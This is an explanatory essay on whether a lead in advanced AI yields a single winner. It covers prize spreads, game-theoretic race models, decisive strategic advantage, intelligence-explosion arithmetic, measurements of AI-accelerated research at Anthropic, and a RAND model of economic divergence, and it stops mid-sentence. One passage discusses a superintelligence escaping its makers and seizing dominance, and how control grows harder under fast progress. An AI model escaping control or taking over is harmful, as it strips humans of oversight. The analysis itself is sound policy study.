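# Does a lead in advanced AI produce a single winner, and how do large prizes shape the race?

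## What counts as a lead, a prize and a single winner

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among governments, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The leading companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. They build AI models at or near the best level yet reached. The governments that matter most are those of the United States and China. Much of the urgency comes from a belief about how the race will end, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. AI systems that improve AI systems might then quickly turn AGI into superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any human. Some writers think that whoever reached superintelligence first could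 take over the world.

Whether that belief is true, and how it changes the behaviour of people who hold it, are separate questions. Both need some vocabulary.

### Three contests under one name

Talk of "the AI race" runs together three contests with different players and different prizes:

- Companies compete for a market. The prize is profit, and a company can win it with technology barely better than a rival's.
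- States compete for military and economic power over one another.
- Any project at all, whether a company, a government or an alliance, might compete for control of the future, meaning a position from which one party decides how the world goes and nobody can stop it.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre describe five races between the United States and China: to innovate at the frontier, to use AI for national security, to spread it through the economy, to supply the world's AI infrastructure, and a "race to the bottom" on safety that both sides should want to avoid. They think the US has a narrow lead at the frontier and a much shakier position in the other races. They argue that it could reach AGI first and still lose the broader contest.

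### Leads, prizes and odds

A lead is how far one project is ahead of the next. One can measure it in months, as the time until the runner-up has what the leader has now, or in capability, as how much better the leader's system is today. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the capability of AI systems doubles every year and the runner-up is six months behind. The leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the runner-up's. If progress speeds up so that capability doubles every month, and the gap shrinks to three months, the leader's system is eight times as capable.

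The prize is everything a competitor expects to gain by winning, such as profit, security or power. The prize spread is the difference between what the winner gets and what a loser gets. If two colleagues earn the same fixed salary, the spread is zero, because the better worker earns nothing extra. In a tennis final that pays $2 million to the winner and $1 million to the loser, the spread is $1 million. When two inventors race to patent the same device, the one who files a day late may get nothing, and the spread is then the whole prize. The patent race is winner-take-all, meaning that one competitor gets nearly the whole prize and the others get nearly nothing.

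In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) call the payoff to the first country to develop AGI *A* and the payoff to the other country *B*. They assume that *B* is positive because a country that comes second can still adopt the technology. The spread is *A* − *B*. If AGI were worth 100 to the first country and 95 to the second, the prize would be large but neither country would have much reason to hurry. If it were worth 100 to the first and 5 to the second, both would have a strong reason to hurry.

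Contest decisiveness is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A common way to write it down is the Tullock contest function, which *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) applies to combat between two sides with resources $r_1$ and $r_2$:

$$p_1 = \frac{r_1^{\gamma}}{r_1^{\gamma} + r_2^{\gamma}}$$

Here $p_1$ is side 1's chance of winning, and the exponent $\gamma$ sets how decisive an advantage in resources is. If side 1 has ten percent more resources than side 2, its chance is 52 percent with $\gamma = 1$, as in a raffle where it holds 11 of the 21 tickets. Its chance rises to 72 percent with $\gamma = 10$ and 99 percent with $\gamma = 50$.

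The raffle is winner-take-all because one ticket takes the pot, but it is not very decisive because holding slightly more tickets barely helps. So even if AI has a winner-take-all prize, it doesn't follow that the current front-runner will get it. The economist Li Gan separates these two properties in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models three labs competing for commercial leadership. One number sets how much of the industry's value is at stake in the contest (half, in the baseline), and another sets how strongly early arrival improves a lab's odds. In the baseline, early arrival has a modest effect. A lab that arrives a month before both rivals has about a 35 percent chance of the prize instead of 33, and a lab a full year ahead has about 55 percent. Gan chose the second number so that the labs in the model would put half their compute into research,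 so it is not a measurement of any real market.

### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example with two states, each of which either holds back from building superintelligence or races to build it. State 1's payoff comes first in each cell. (Their own table fits their text only if one reads the column player's payoff first, so the order here is the reverse of theirs.)

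| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State 1 races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both states hold back, each gets 10, and a state that raced alone would get 2. If both race, each gets 1, and a state that held back alone would get 0. Neither state gains by switching alone in either case, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria, though both states would much prefer the one where they hold back. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma because each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. They give racing alone a payoff of only 2 because they think it risks war, loss of control over the AI, and the end of democracy in the country that wins.

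If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 12, racing beats holding back whatever the rival does (12 against 10 if the rival holds back, 1 against 0 if it races). The only equilibrium left is the one where both race and both get 1, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. People who disagree only about the payoff for racing alone can therefore disagree completely about whether restraint is possible.

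### Why the first project might win everything

The usual term for the most extreme prize is a decisive strategic advantage, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis. A project that used such an advantage might create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems. It could also choose not to use the advantage.

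Katja Grace summarises Bostrom's reasoning in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). In his historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next, which normally isn't enough to conquer anybody. But the same lead in time would produce a larger lead in capability if AI progress became very rapid, as in an intelligence explosion, where AI systems do the work of improving AI systems and each gain speeds the next. A runner-up could begin its own intelligence explosion before the leader's had finished and still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence. Bostrom also lists things that would change the gap: how quickly ideas spread, whether governments regulate the leader or seize its winnings, and how easy it is to stay ahead once far ahead.

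The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano contributed a reply to the same post, arguing that new technologies usually spread for two reasons. A small group with an invention earns more by selling or leasing it than by hoarding it, and it will do further research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its technical edge makes up for its small size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a project that spends $100 billion would need a hundredfold gain, and spending that much on AI no longer looks absurd. He also asked anyone who expects a decisive advantage from AI to explain why it would be unlike other technologies, and that demand still seems right.

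### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for a single winner has four premises:

1. A lead in AI widens instead of shrinking.
2. The lead lasts long enough for the leader to use it.
3. The lead converts into power over rivals.
4. The winner stays in control of what it has built.

The argument depends on all four premises. If each has a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 24 percent.

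Whether a lead widens depends partly on what the leader can keep to itself. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) offered a toy model in which each project produces innovations at its own rate and either publishes them for everyone to use or hoards them. If the leader hoards 11 a month and the runner-up hoards 10, the leader's edge grows every month, even though the rest of the world together invents far more than the leader does. Leaks, spying and sales all shrink the hoard. Based on this model and an analogy with the Industrial Revolution, Kokotajlo argued that there was at least a 30 percent chance that some project could gain a decisive strategic advantage without any sudden jump in capability. Kokotajlo later added a note saying that the post "made a big mistake", so the 30 percent deserves little weight, though the model still shows clearly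 how a lead could grow. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* models an economic lead that reinforces itself until rivals cannot catch up.

A lead can widen and still end before the leader has time to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect states that are falling behind to consider sabotage and even military strikes, since they would see the alternative as subjection. How much time the leader needs is disputed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion. But the writer Dan Wang, quoted by Sam Roggeveen in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, thinks Chinese labs are behind American ones, though not by years, and would probably follow closely if the Americans reached superintelligence.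 Unless the advantage were decisive immediately, Wang doubts that the US could keep a monopoly on superintelligence, since it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. The atomic monopoly lasted four years, and the US did not turn it into control of the world.

A lead can also last for decades without delivering power. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the US was stronger by every measure but failed to get the political outcome it wanted. The US limited its own means in these wars, so they can't settle what a state with superintelligence could do, but they do show that being much more powerful is different from having a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman add two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The leap in military capability has to be extremely rapid, or rivals will keep pace with projects of their own, and it has to undermine nuclear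 deterrence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI may become enormously powerful, but they doubt that it would give the leader a decisive advantage over a rival close behind. If today's AI is at capability level 1, an AI at level 10 might give its owner total superiority over a rival still at level 1, but very little over a rival at level 9. In a close race the rival is at level 9, so the leader gets a decisive advantage only if being one level ahead is enough.

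A market winner need not be a world power either. A company could supply nearly all the AI in use and still answer to a government with courts and an army. Christiano thought it significantly more likely that someone would confiscate a dominant AI firm's assets by force than that the firm would start seizing the world's resources. Katja Grace notes that all the copies of one AI could together be worth more than the rest of humanity's efforts and still give no one a strategic advantage, because thousands of different customers control them and use them for different ends. Conversely, a state could gain great power from AI that its own companies sell at thin margins in fierce competition.

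Rendall and colleagues note that a superintelligence that escaped its makers might itself gain the dominance the winning state had hoped for. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a decisive lead also imply this danger. An AI able to defeat a great power's military could also threaten the state that built it, and they expect control to be hardest under the very fast progress that would make a lead decisive. Even if the AI obeyed orders, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so the winner might be those few people rather than the country as a whole.

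### When the prize is only a belief

Competitors have to choose before anyone knows what the prize is worth, so they act on an estimate. In Abraham and colleagues' notation, a country with probability *p* of being first expects *B* + *p*(*A* − *B*), before counting the risks of going faster. If speeding up raises *p* by 0.2, a government that believes the spread, *A* − *B*, is 95 expects to gain 19. A government that believes the spread is 5 expects to gain 1, and may well decide that the extra danger isn't worth it. Two governments that both believe the spread is 95 will race, and bear the full risks of racing, even if it is actually 5.

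Mateusz asks what would happen if the US raced for a decisive advantage that turned out to be unattainable. One possibility is a standoff like the nuclear one, in which both sides have AI-enhanced forces, neither dares to strike first, and proxy wars might escalate. Mateusz found no clear sign that China's leadership was seeking world domination through AI, and warns that an American crash programme to beat China to it could prompt China to start one. Rendall and colleagues, writing more than a year later, still judge that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence. They also think that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if no such strike were possible.

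## How AI that speeds up AI research could widen a lead

The first premise of the case for a single winner is that a lead in AI widens. We wouldn't expect this of most technologies, because followers can copy what worked, skip what failed and hire the people who did the original work. AI might be different because AI can do AI research. A lab whose models can do research gets more research done, which produces better models, which do the next round of research faster. The leading lab enters this loop first, and for a while its rivals still depend mostly on people.

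Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine a version of the loop in which AI systems can do everything a remote research worker at an AI company does, but the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Further gains then have to come from software, which includes algorithms, training methods, data and the tools around a model. If progress still accelerates, they call it a software intelligence explosion. This version is the most worrying for rivals because the leader wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories.

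### The arithmetic of a head start

Suppose AI takes over the research at the leading lab and makes it four times as fast. A follower on the same path is six months behind and still works at the old speed, so it needs six months to reach the point where the leader sped up. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 24. The gap in capability therefore grows from six months of progress at the old speed to 24.

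If the follower now speeds up fourfold as well, the gap stops growing. The follower is still six calendar months behind, but those six months now cover as much progress as 24 months did at the old speed.

The calendar lag can even shrink while the capability gap grows. Suppose the follower rents the leader's latest public model, or picks up some leaked ideas, and works twice as fast as before while it catches up. It reaches the leader's old position in three months, and the leader has made 12 old months of progress in that time. Once both labs work at the fourfold speed, the follower is three calendar months behind instead of six, and 12 old months behind in capability instead of six. In general, if the original lag is $L$, the leader's speed-up is $s$ and the follower's speed-up while catching up is $c$, then

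$$\text{capability gap} = L \times \frac{s}{c}, \qquad \text{calendar lag} = \frac{L}{c}$$

provided that the follower also reaches speed $s$ in the end.

| Follower's speed while catching up | Capability gap afterwards | Calendar lag afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Old speed | 24 old months | 6 months |
| Twice the old speed | 12 old months | 3 months |
| Four times the old speed | 6 old months | 1.5 months |

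AI that speeds up research widens a lead only to the extent that rivals don't get the same speed-up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much faster a better model can make a researcher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This was a small pilot on a single task with a clear number to improve, so the ratio could be quite different in messier research. But a lab can use its newest model before selling it, and the result suggests that even one or two model generations of exclusive use could matter.

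### When the loop accelerates and when it fizzles

The fourfold speed-up above happens once and then stays constant. In an intelligence explosion, research keeps getting faster. Whether that happens depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

Eth and Davidson show this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three times as many papers, the two researchers need three months to write all six. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

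Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The first takes two months, the second one and a half, and the third a little over one. The model then predicts infinite progress after eight months, but in reality physical limits, which the model leaves out, would stop the acceleration at some point. Doublings speed up only if each takes less than twice as much research as the last.

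Their measure of this is $r$, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If $T_n$ is the time that the $n$th doubling takes, then

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

With $r = 0.7$, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. With $r = 1$, all doublings take equally long, and with $r = 3$, each takes 63 percent as long as the one before. An explosion therefore requires $r$ above 1.

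The same formula can be used to calculate how a lead changes, though Eth and Davidson do not do this. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes a month, and a follower enters an identical loop six months later without copying the leader. The table compares the quality of the two labs' software.

| Returns to research | When the follower enters | One year after the leader entered | Two years after |
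|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 0.7$ | Leader about 14 times ahead | About 3 times | Less than 2 times |
| $r = 1$ | 64 times | 64 times | 64 times |
| $r = 3$ | Leader has already reached the limits of software | Follower has reached them too | No gap |

The leader gets a large edge in every row, even when progress fizzles, but it keeps that edge permanently only when $r$ is exactly 1. With $r = 3$, the leader's doubling times add up to less than three months, so it would hit the ceiling before the follower had started, and the follower would later reach the same ceiling. A lead from this loop is better thought of as a period when one project is far ahead, and whether that project gains anything permanent depends on what it does during that period.

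Estimates of $r$ are rough. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Eth and Davidson use, compared the growth in efficiency of image-recognition software with the growth in the number of researchers and got a median of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. These figures leave out new capabilities, so Eth and Davidson adjust them upwards and guess that $r$ is about 1 to 4. By that estimate an explosion is more likely than not, but the tipping point of 1 is at the bottom of the range, and $r$ has to fall eventually as software nears its limits.

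*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, adds three factors that $r$ leaves out: how much research speeds up at the moment of full automation, how far software is from its limits, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Even at three years of progress per year, a six-month lead would become roughly eighteen months of progress at the old speed, if the follower stayed at that speed for those six months.

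### How much of the research AI already does

The loop can now be studied with data as well as theory. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a way to track how much of a lab's research AI performs. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Its model Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

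Claude led about 26 percent of the work by August, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervised. More than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration between Claude and people, and none of it was fully autonomous. The exact figures deserve little weight because the company's own model did the grading, but the rise over six months is harder to explain by a lenient grader, as long as the same one judged both months.

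The share of research work that AI does doesn't measure how much faster research gets, though. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that tasks AI doesn't accelerate can cap the gain. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half stays as slow as before, even infinitely fast coding only doubles output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing, or about a fortyfold gain. Redwood thought that estimate was far too high.

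METR then worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen staff and examining internal data on models, computing and staffing for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

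This is the best evidence so far that the loop has started, but the size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The benchmarks also consist largely of well-specified tasks. A study of one company also can't show whether that company is pulling away from its rivals. If the others have doubled their speed as well, the capability gap stays the same, as in the last row of the first table but on a smaller scale.

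One detail of the study does bear on leads. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it was withholding confidential details that might help rival labs speed up. So Anthropic thinks it knows things about speeding up research that its competitors don't, and that could help them catch up faster. Kokotajlo assumed this kind of hoarding in his toy model.

### Chips, experiments and time

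Even a perfect AI researcher has to run experiments, and experiments need chips. If a million automated researchers share a lab's hardware, most of them will be waiting to use it. The objection also undermines the estimates of $r$. Computing power was growing quickly during the years they cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra hardware. The value of $r$ could be well below 1 if hardware were fixed.

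Eth and Davidson accept that this would slow progress but offer several replies. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Labs can also experiment on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And plentiful AI labour could get more out of each experiment by catching bugs before a run starts or stopping a run as soon as the answer is clear. The extrapolation reply seems the weakest to sceptics, because an ability that appears only in large models can't show up in a small test. Eth and Davidson themselves concede that small experiments may stop being informative as models advance.

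People can now test the claim that AI could choose better experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions but without AI help in designing experiments, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

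Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same scores as the best human attempts with 2.3 times less computing, although the interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Each attempt used one chip and ran one experiment at a time, so the model also reached the experts' result in less than half the hours. This kind of improvement is well suited to a lab with a fixed number of chips.

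But Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration when they compared final scores regardless of how much computing each model used. Those scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models now match an expert's result much sooner, but the amount by which they then surpass it is growing only at the old rate. The final scores may matter more for a loop that has to keep finding new ideas. The problems also give quick, clear feedback, which a lot of frontier research does not.

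TasteVal gives the model a research problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can pick a good one. Models seem weaker at a related skill, judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing and an estimated 77 percent for another human. People may need to choose the direction of research for a while yet, and while they do, they limit how fast AI can speed up AI research.

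Training time is a separate obstacle. If each new generation of models takes three months to train, the loop can repeat only four times a year, however capable the researchers are. Labs could partly get around this limit in two ways. They could use efficiency gains to shorten the runs, as Eth and Davidson suggest, though the same gains couldn't also be used to train larger models. They could also improve models between runs through fine-tuning and better tools.

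The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic has described a scenario of full self-improvement in which only computing power limits progress. In that scenario, a lab that automated its research first could lose its lead to a lab that automated later but had three times as many chips.

### What forecasters now expect

METR's result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's own figures that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

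Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that $r$ stays high and that none of the obstacles above slows progress. Jaffe and Sherburn took a more structured approach, putting their own trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing model for forecasting AI progress. Its median date for superintelligence moved from the middle of 2030 to late 2028, and the probability that better choice of experiments would be enough on its own to sustain an explosion rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this substitution naive too, and it relies on the trend in efficiency rather than the flat trend in final scores.

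These dates for when the loop might run away are earlier than most forecasters would have given a year ago, but they leave open who would benefit. *When AI Builds AI*, by the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Rivals might therefore not learn that the leader had entered the fast part of the loop until the gap had opened.

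### One project or many

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* who would benefit from AI that speeds up AI research. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design could go from modest ability to vast superiority in weeks or less, and that this could happen inside a single project. He compared it to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is slightly smaller than the last but keeps growing on its own if each is slightly larger. The condition that $r$ exceed 1 is a modern version of the same idea.

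Hanson expected AI to transform the economy quickly, but with many projects advancing together. He thought ability comes mainly from a large stock of accumulated knowledge and specialised tools, which no small team could build alone. Teams would buy from one another, copy one another and lose staff to one another. His example was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer of the 1960s whose laboratory built tools such as the mouse partly to get better at building tools. Despite this loop of self-improvement, Engelbart's group did not come to dominate the computer industry, let alone the world. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse does almost nothing to improve the brain that designs the next mouse, whereas an AI that redesigns itself is improving the designer.

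Hanson and Yudkowsky have each been partly right. Very general models trained in similar ways do work that Hanson expected to need many specialised systems. But building them took enormous resources, and several companies did it at about the same time, which looks more like Hanson's scenario than a small team in a basement. Engelbart is also a weaker precedent now than in 2008, because a tool that leads a quarter of the research at a frontier lab is much closer to Yudkowsky's self-improvement loop than the computer mouse was.

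How far AI-automated research widens a lead depends mainly on how much of what each lab learns leaks to the others, and how fast. Labs that automate at the same time and share most of what they learn speed up together. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, a small difference in quality can still grow, because the lab with the better models has better automated researchers and improves faster at every step. So labs that automate at the same time won't necessarily stay level. Automating together does shorten the period when only the leader has the speedup, and the size of the lead depends mainly on the length of that period.

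Later arguments also drop Yudkowsky's assumption that the change must be sudden. Eth and Davidson stress that the explosion they describe needs no jump in capability, only ordinary improvements that feed back into research. In Kokotajlo's hoarding model, a lead can likewise grow a little every month. In the table above, growth at $r = 1$ is completely smooth, yet the follower still ends up 64 times behind. The world can therefore become very unequal without a sudden takeoff if followers can't copy the leader.

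It remains unclear whether anyone could turn faster AI research into a decisive lead. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a RAND strategy paper that lists this question among five main uncertainties about superintelligence and gives the spread of the technology as one reason a decisive lead may be impossible. The leader can limit that spread somewhat by not selling access to its best model, which rivals could use to speed up their own research, but it would then lose revenue that would have paid for the next model.

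## How deployment and reinvestment could make an economic lead permanent

AI could also widen a lead outside the laboratory. A country that puts AI to work across its economy earns more, and it can spend the extra income on chips and data centres that let it use still more AI. A rival with equally good models might fall behind because it uses them less. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) models these feedback loops to find when an early lead fades and when it keeps growing.

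### Four gaps between two economies

The model has a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or an alliance. They can differ in four ways:

- Technology is how productive each unit of labour is, whether a person or an AI does the work.
- Deployment is how much labour the economy has per human worker once AI workers are included.
- Hardware is the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI.
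- Capital is everything else used in production, such as factories.

Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means equality, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. If $x$, $z$ and $k$ are the gaps in technology, deployment and capital, the gap in income per person is

$$y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)$$

where 0.3 is roughly capital's usual share of income. Sytsma runs the model with two kinds of capital market. If investors respond at once to higher productivity, a twofold lead in productivity becomes a twofold lead in income. If capital has to build up out of savings, the same lead is worth only 1.6 times the follower's income at first and approaches twofold over the years. Slow capital markets delay the income gap without closing it.

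Leaving out the head start, the gaps change each year as follows ($h$ is the hardware gap, and a dot means the rate of change):

$$\dot{x} = \lambda_x x + \beta z \qquad \dot{z} = \lambda_z z + \rho x \qquad \dot{h} = \lambda_h h + \mu y$$

The three $\lambda$s describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative value means the gap shrinks, for example because the follower copies the leader. With $\lambda_x = -0.14$, the technology gap halves about every five years. The other three numbers connect the gaps: $\beta$ is how much an economy's technology improves through use, $\rho$ is how much better technology increases use, and $\mu$ is how much extra income goes into hardware. When the leader's edge in deployment outgrows its edge in hardware, a hardware shortage limits deployment, and $h$ replaces $z$ in the first equation because an economy can't learn from AI that it lacks the hardware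 to run.

The head start is a temporary boost to the leader's gaps that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. At its largest, it gives the leader about a sevenfold edge in technology, deployment or hardware. Whether that edge lasts and becomes a decisive economic advantage depends on the feedbacks, not on its initial size. If only $\lambda_x = -0.14$ acts on it, a sevenfold lead in technology falls to 2.7-fold after five years and 1.6-fold after ten. With $\lambda_x = +0.14$, a lead of only 10 percent grows to nearly fivefold in 20 years.

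### Three routes to divergence

The simplest route is technology that improves itself ($\lambda_x > 0$), which is how an intelligence explosion appears in the model. Any positive value of $\lambda_x$ is enough for the gap to grow without limit.

The deployment flywheel works even if technology leaks to the follower. Using AI widely produces data and experience, which improve the technology, which makes it worth using more widely. The gap grows if

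$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

with both $\lambda$s negative. In words, learning from use times the use gained from quality has to exceed the product of the two rates of decay. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps each shrink by 20 percent a year when left alone. A deployment gap of 1 can sustain a technology gap of $\beta/0.2$, which can in turn sustain a deployment gap of $\rho/0.2$ times its own size. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.25, one trip round the loop multiplies the gap by about 1.6 and the leader pulls away. If both are 0.15, it multiplies the gap by about 0.6 and the follower catches up.

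The last route starts when hardware runs short. One might expect a chip shortage to hold the leader back and help the follower, but a richer economy can buy its way out of the shortage sooner. Income pays for hardware, hardware allows more use, use improves technology, and better technology raises income. With fast capital markets, the gap grows if

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

Suppose the technology gap decays at 10 percent a year and the hardware gap at 20 percent. If $\mu = 0.02$, which corresponds to mobilising about 2 percent of GDP for AI infrastructure, learning from use has to be very strong ($\beta$ above 0.9) to make the lead permanent. If $\mu = 0.05$, a $\beta$ above 0.3 is enough.

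*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar loop and notes that it can apply to a single AI company as well as a country, with revenue in place of GDP. A growing company can buy more chips without raising their price much, but a whole economy doing so would probably raise the price of both chips and electricity. The RAND model doesn't include either price.

### What the simulations found

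Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. The 4,000 runs each covered 20 years, with 500 runs for each combination of head start and capital market. Sytsma counted how many runs converged and how many reached a hundredfold gap in income per person. To open a gap that large from an equal start, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire output.

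| Head start | Runs that converge | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes the gaps more extreme but hardly changes how many runs converge, as you'd expect if the feedbacks alone determine whether a gap grows or shrinks.

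The remaining runs, between 16 and 38 percent depending on the row, diverge without reaching a hundredfold gap. On average, the leader in these runs is only about 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years. They count as decisive economic advantages because the gap is still growing, but a government probably couldn't easily tell such a gap from an ordinary lead.

Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had self-reinforcing technology. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the deployment flywheel alone drove only two. The published ranges imply that about 86 percent of the draws without self-reinforcing technology satisfy the flywheel's inequality, but leaders who deploy fast enough to satisfy it run out of hardware, and the reinvestment loop takes over. Sytsma's summary puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion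 and 14.5 without one.

### How much the assumptions decide

Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the draws are positive. Runs with a positive $\lambda_x$ diverge by construction, so at most 37.5 percent of runs could have converged, and about 21 percent did. The finding that roughly four fifths of runs diverge therefore results mostly from the limits chosen for $\lambda_x$.

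It is more informative to separate the two groups. About 2,500 runs had self-reinforcing technology, and 1,942 of them (78 percent) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did (about 5 percent), and more than half converged. One can then combine the groups using any probability that technology reinforces itself:

| Chance that technology reinforces itself | Runs that converge | Runs with a hundredfold gap |
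|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 5% |
| 20% | 45% | 20% |
| 50% | 28% | 42% |
| 62.5% (as in the simulations) | 21% | 51% |
| 100% | 0% | 78% |

People who think an intelligence explosion is unlikely should expect most leads to fade or grow slowly, while people who are sure of one should expect an extreme gap. The model gives neither group much reason to change their minds. It does show that without any self-improving technology, an extreme gap is possible but rare, even though Sytsma let the other feedbacks be very strong (first row of the table).

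The upper limit of 0.50 also has a shaky basis. It comes from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress. Sytsma supposes a fourfold speed-up, counts half of software progress as relevant to the wider economy, and assumes that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader:

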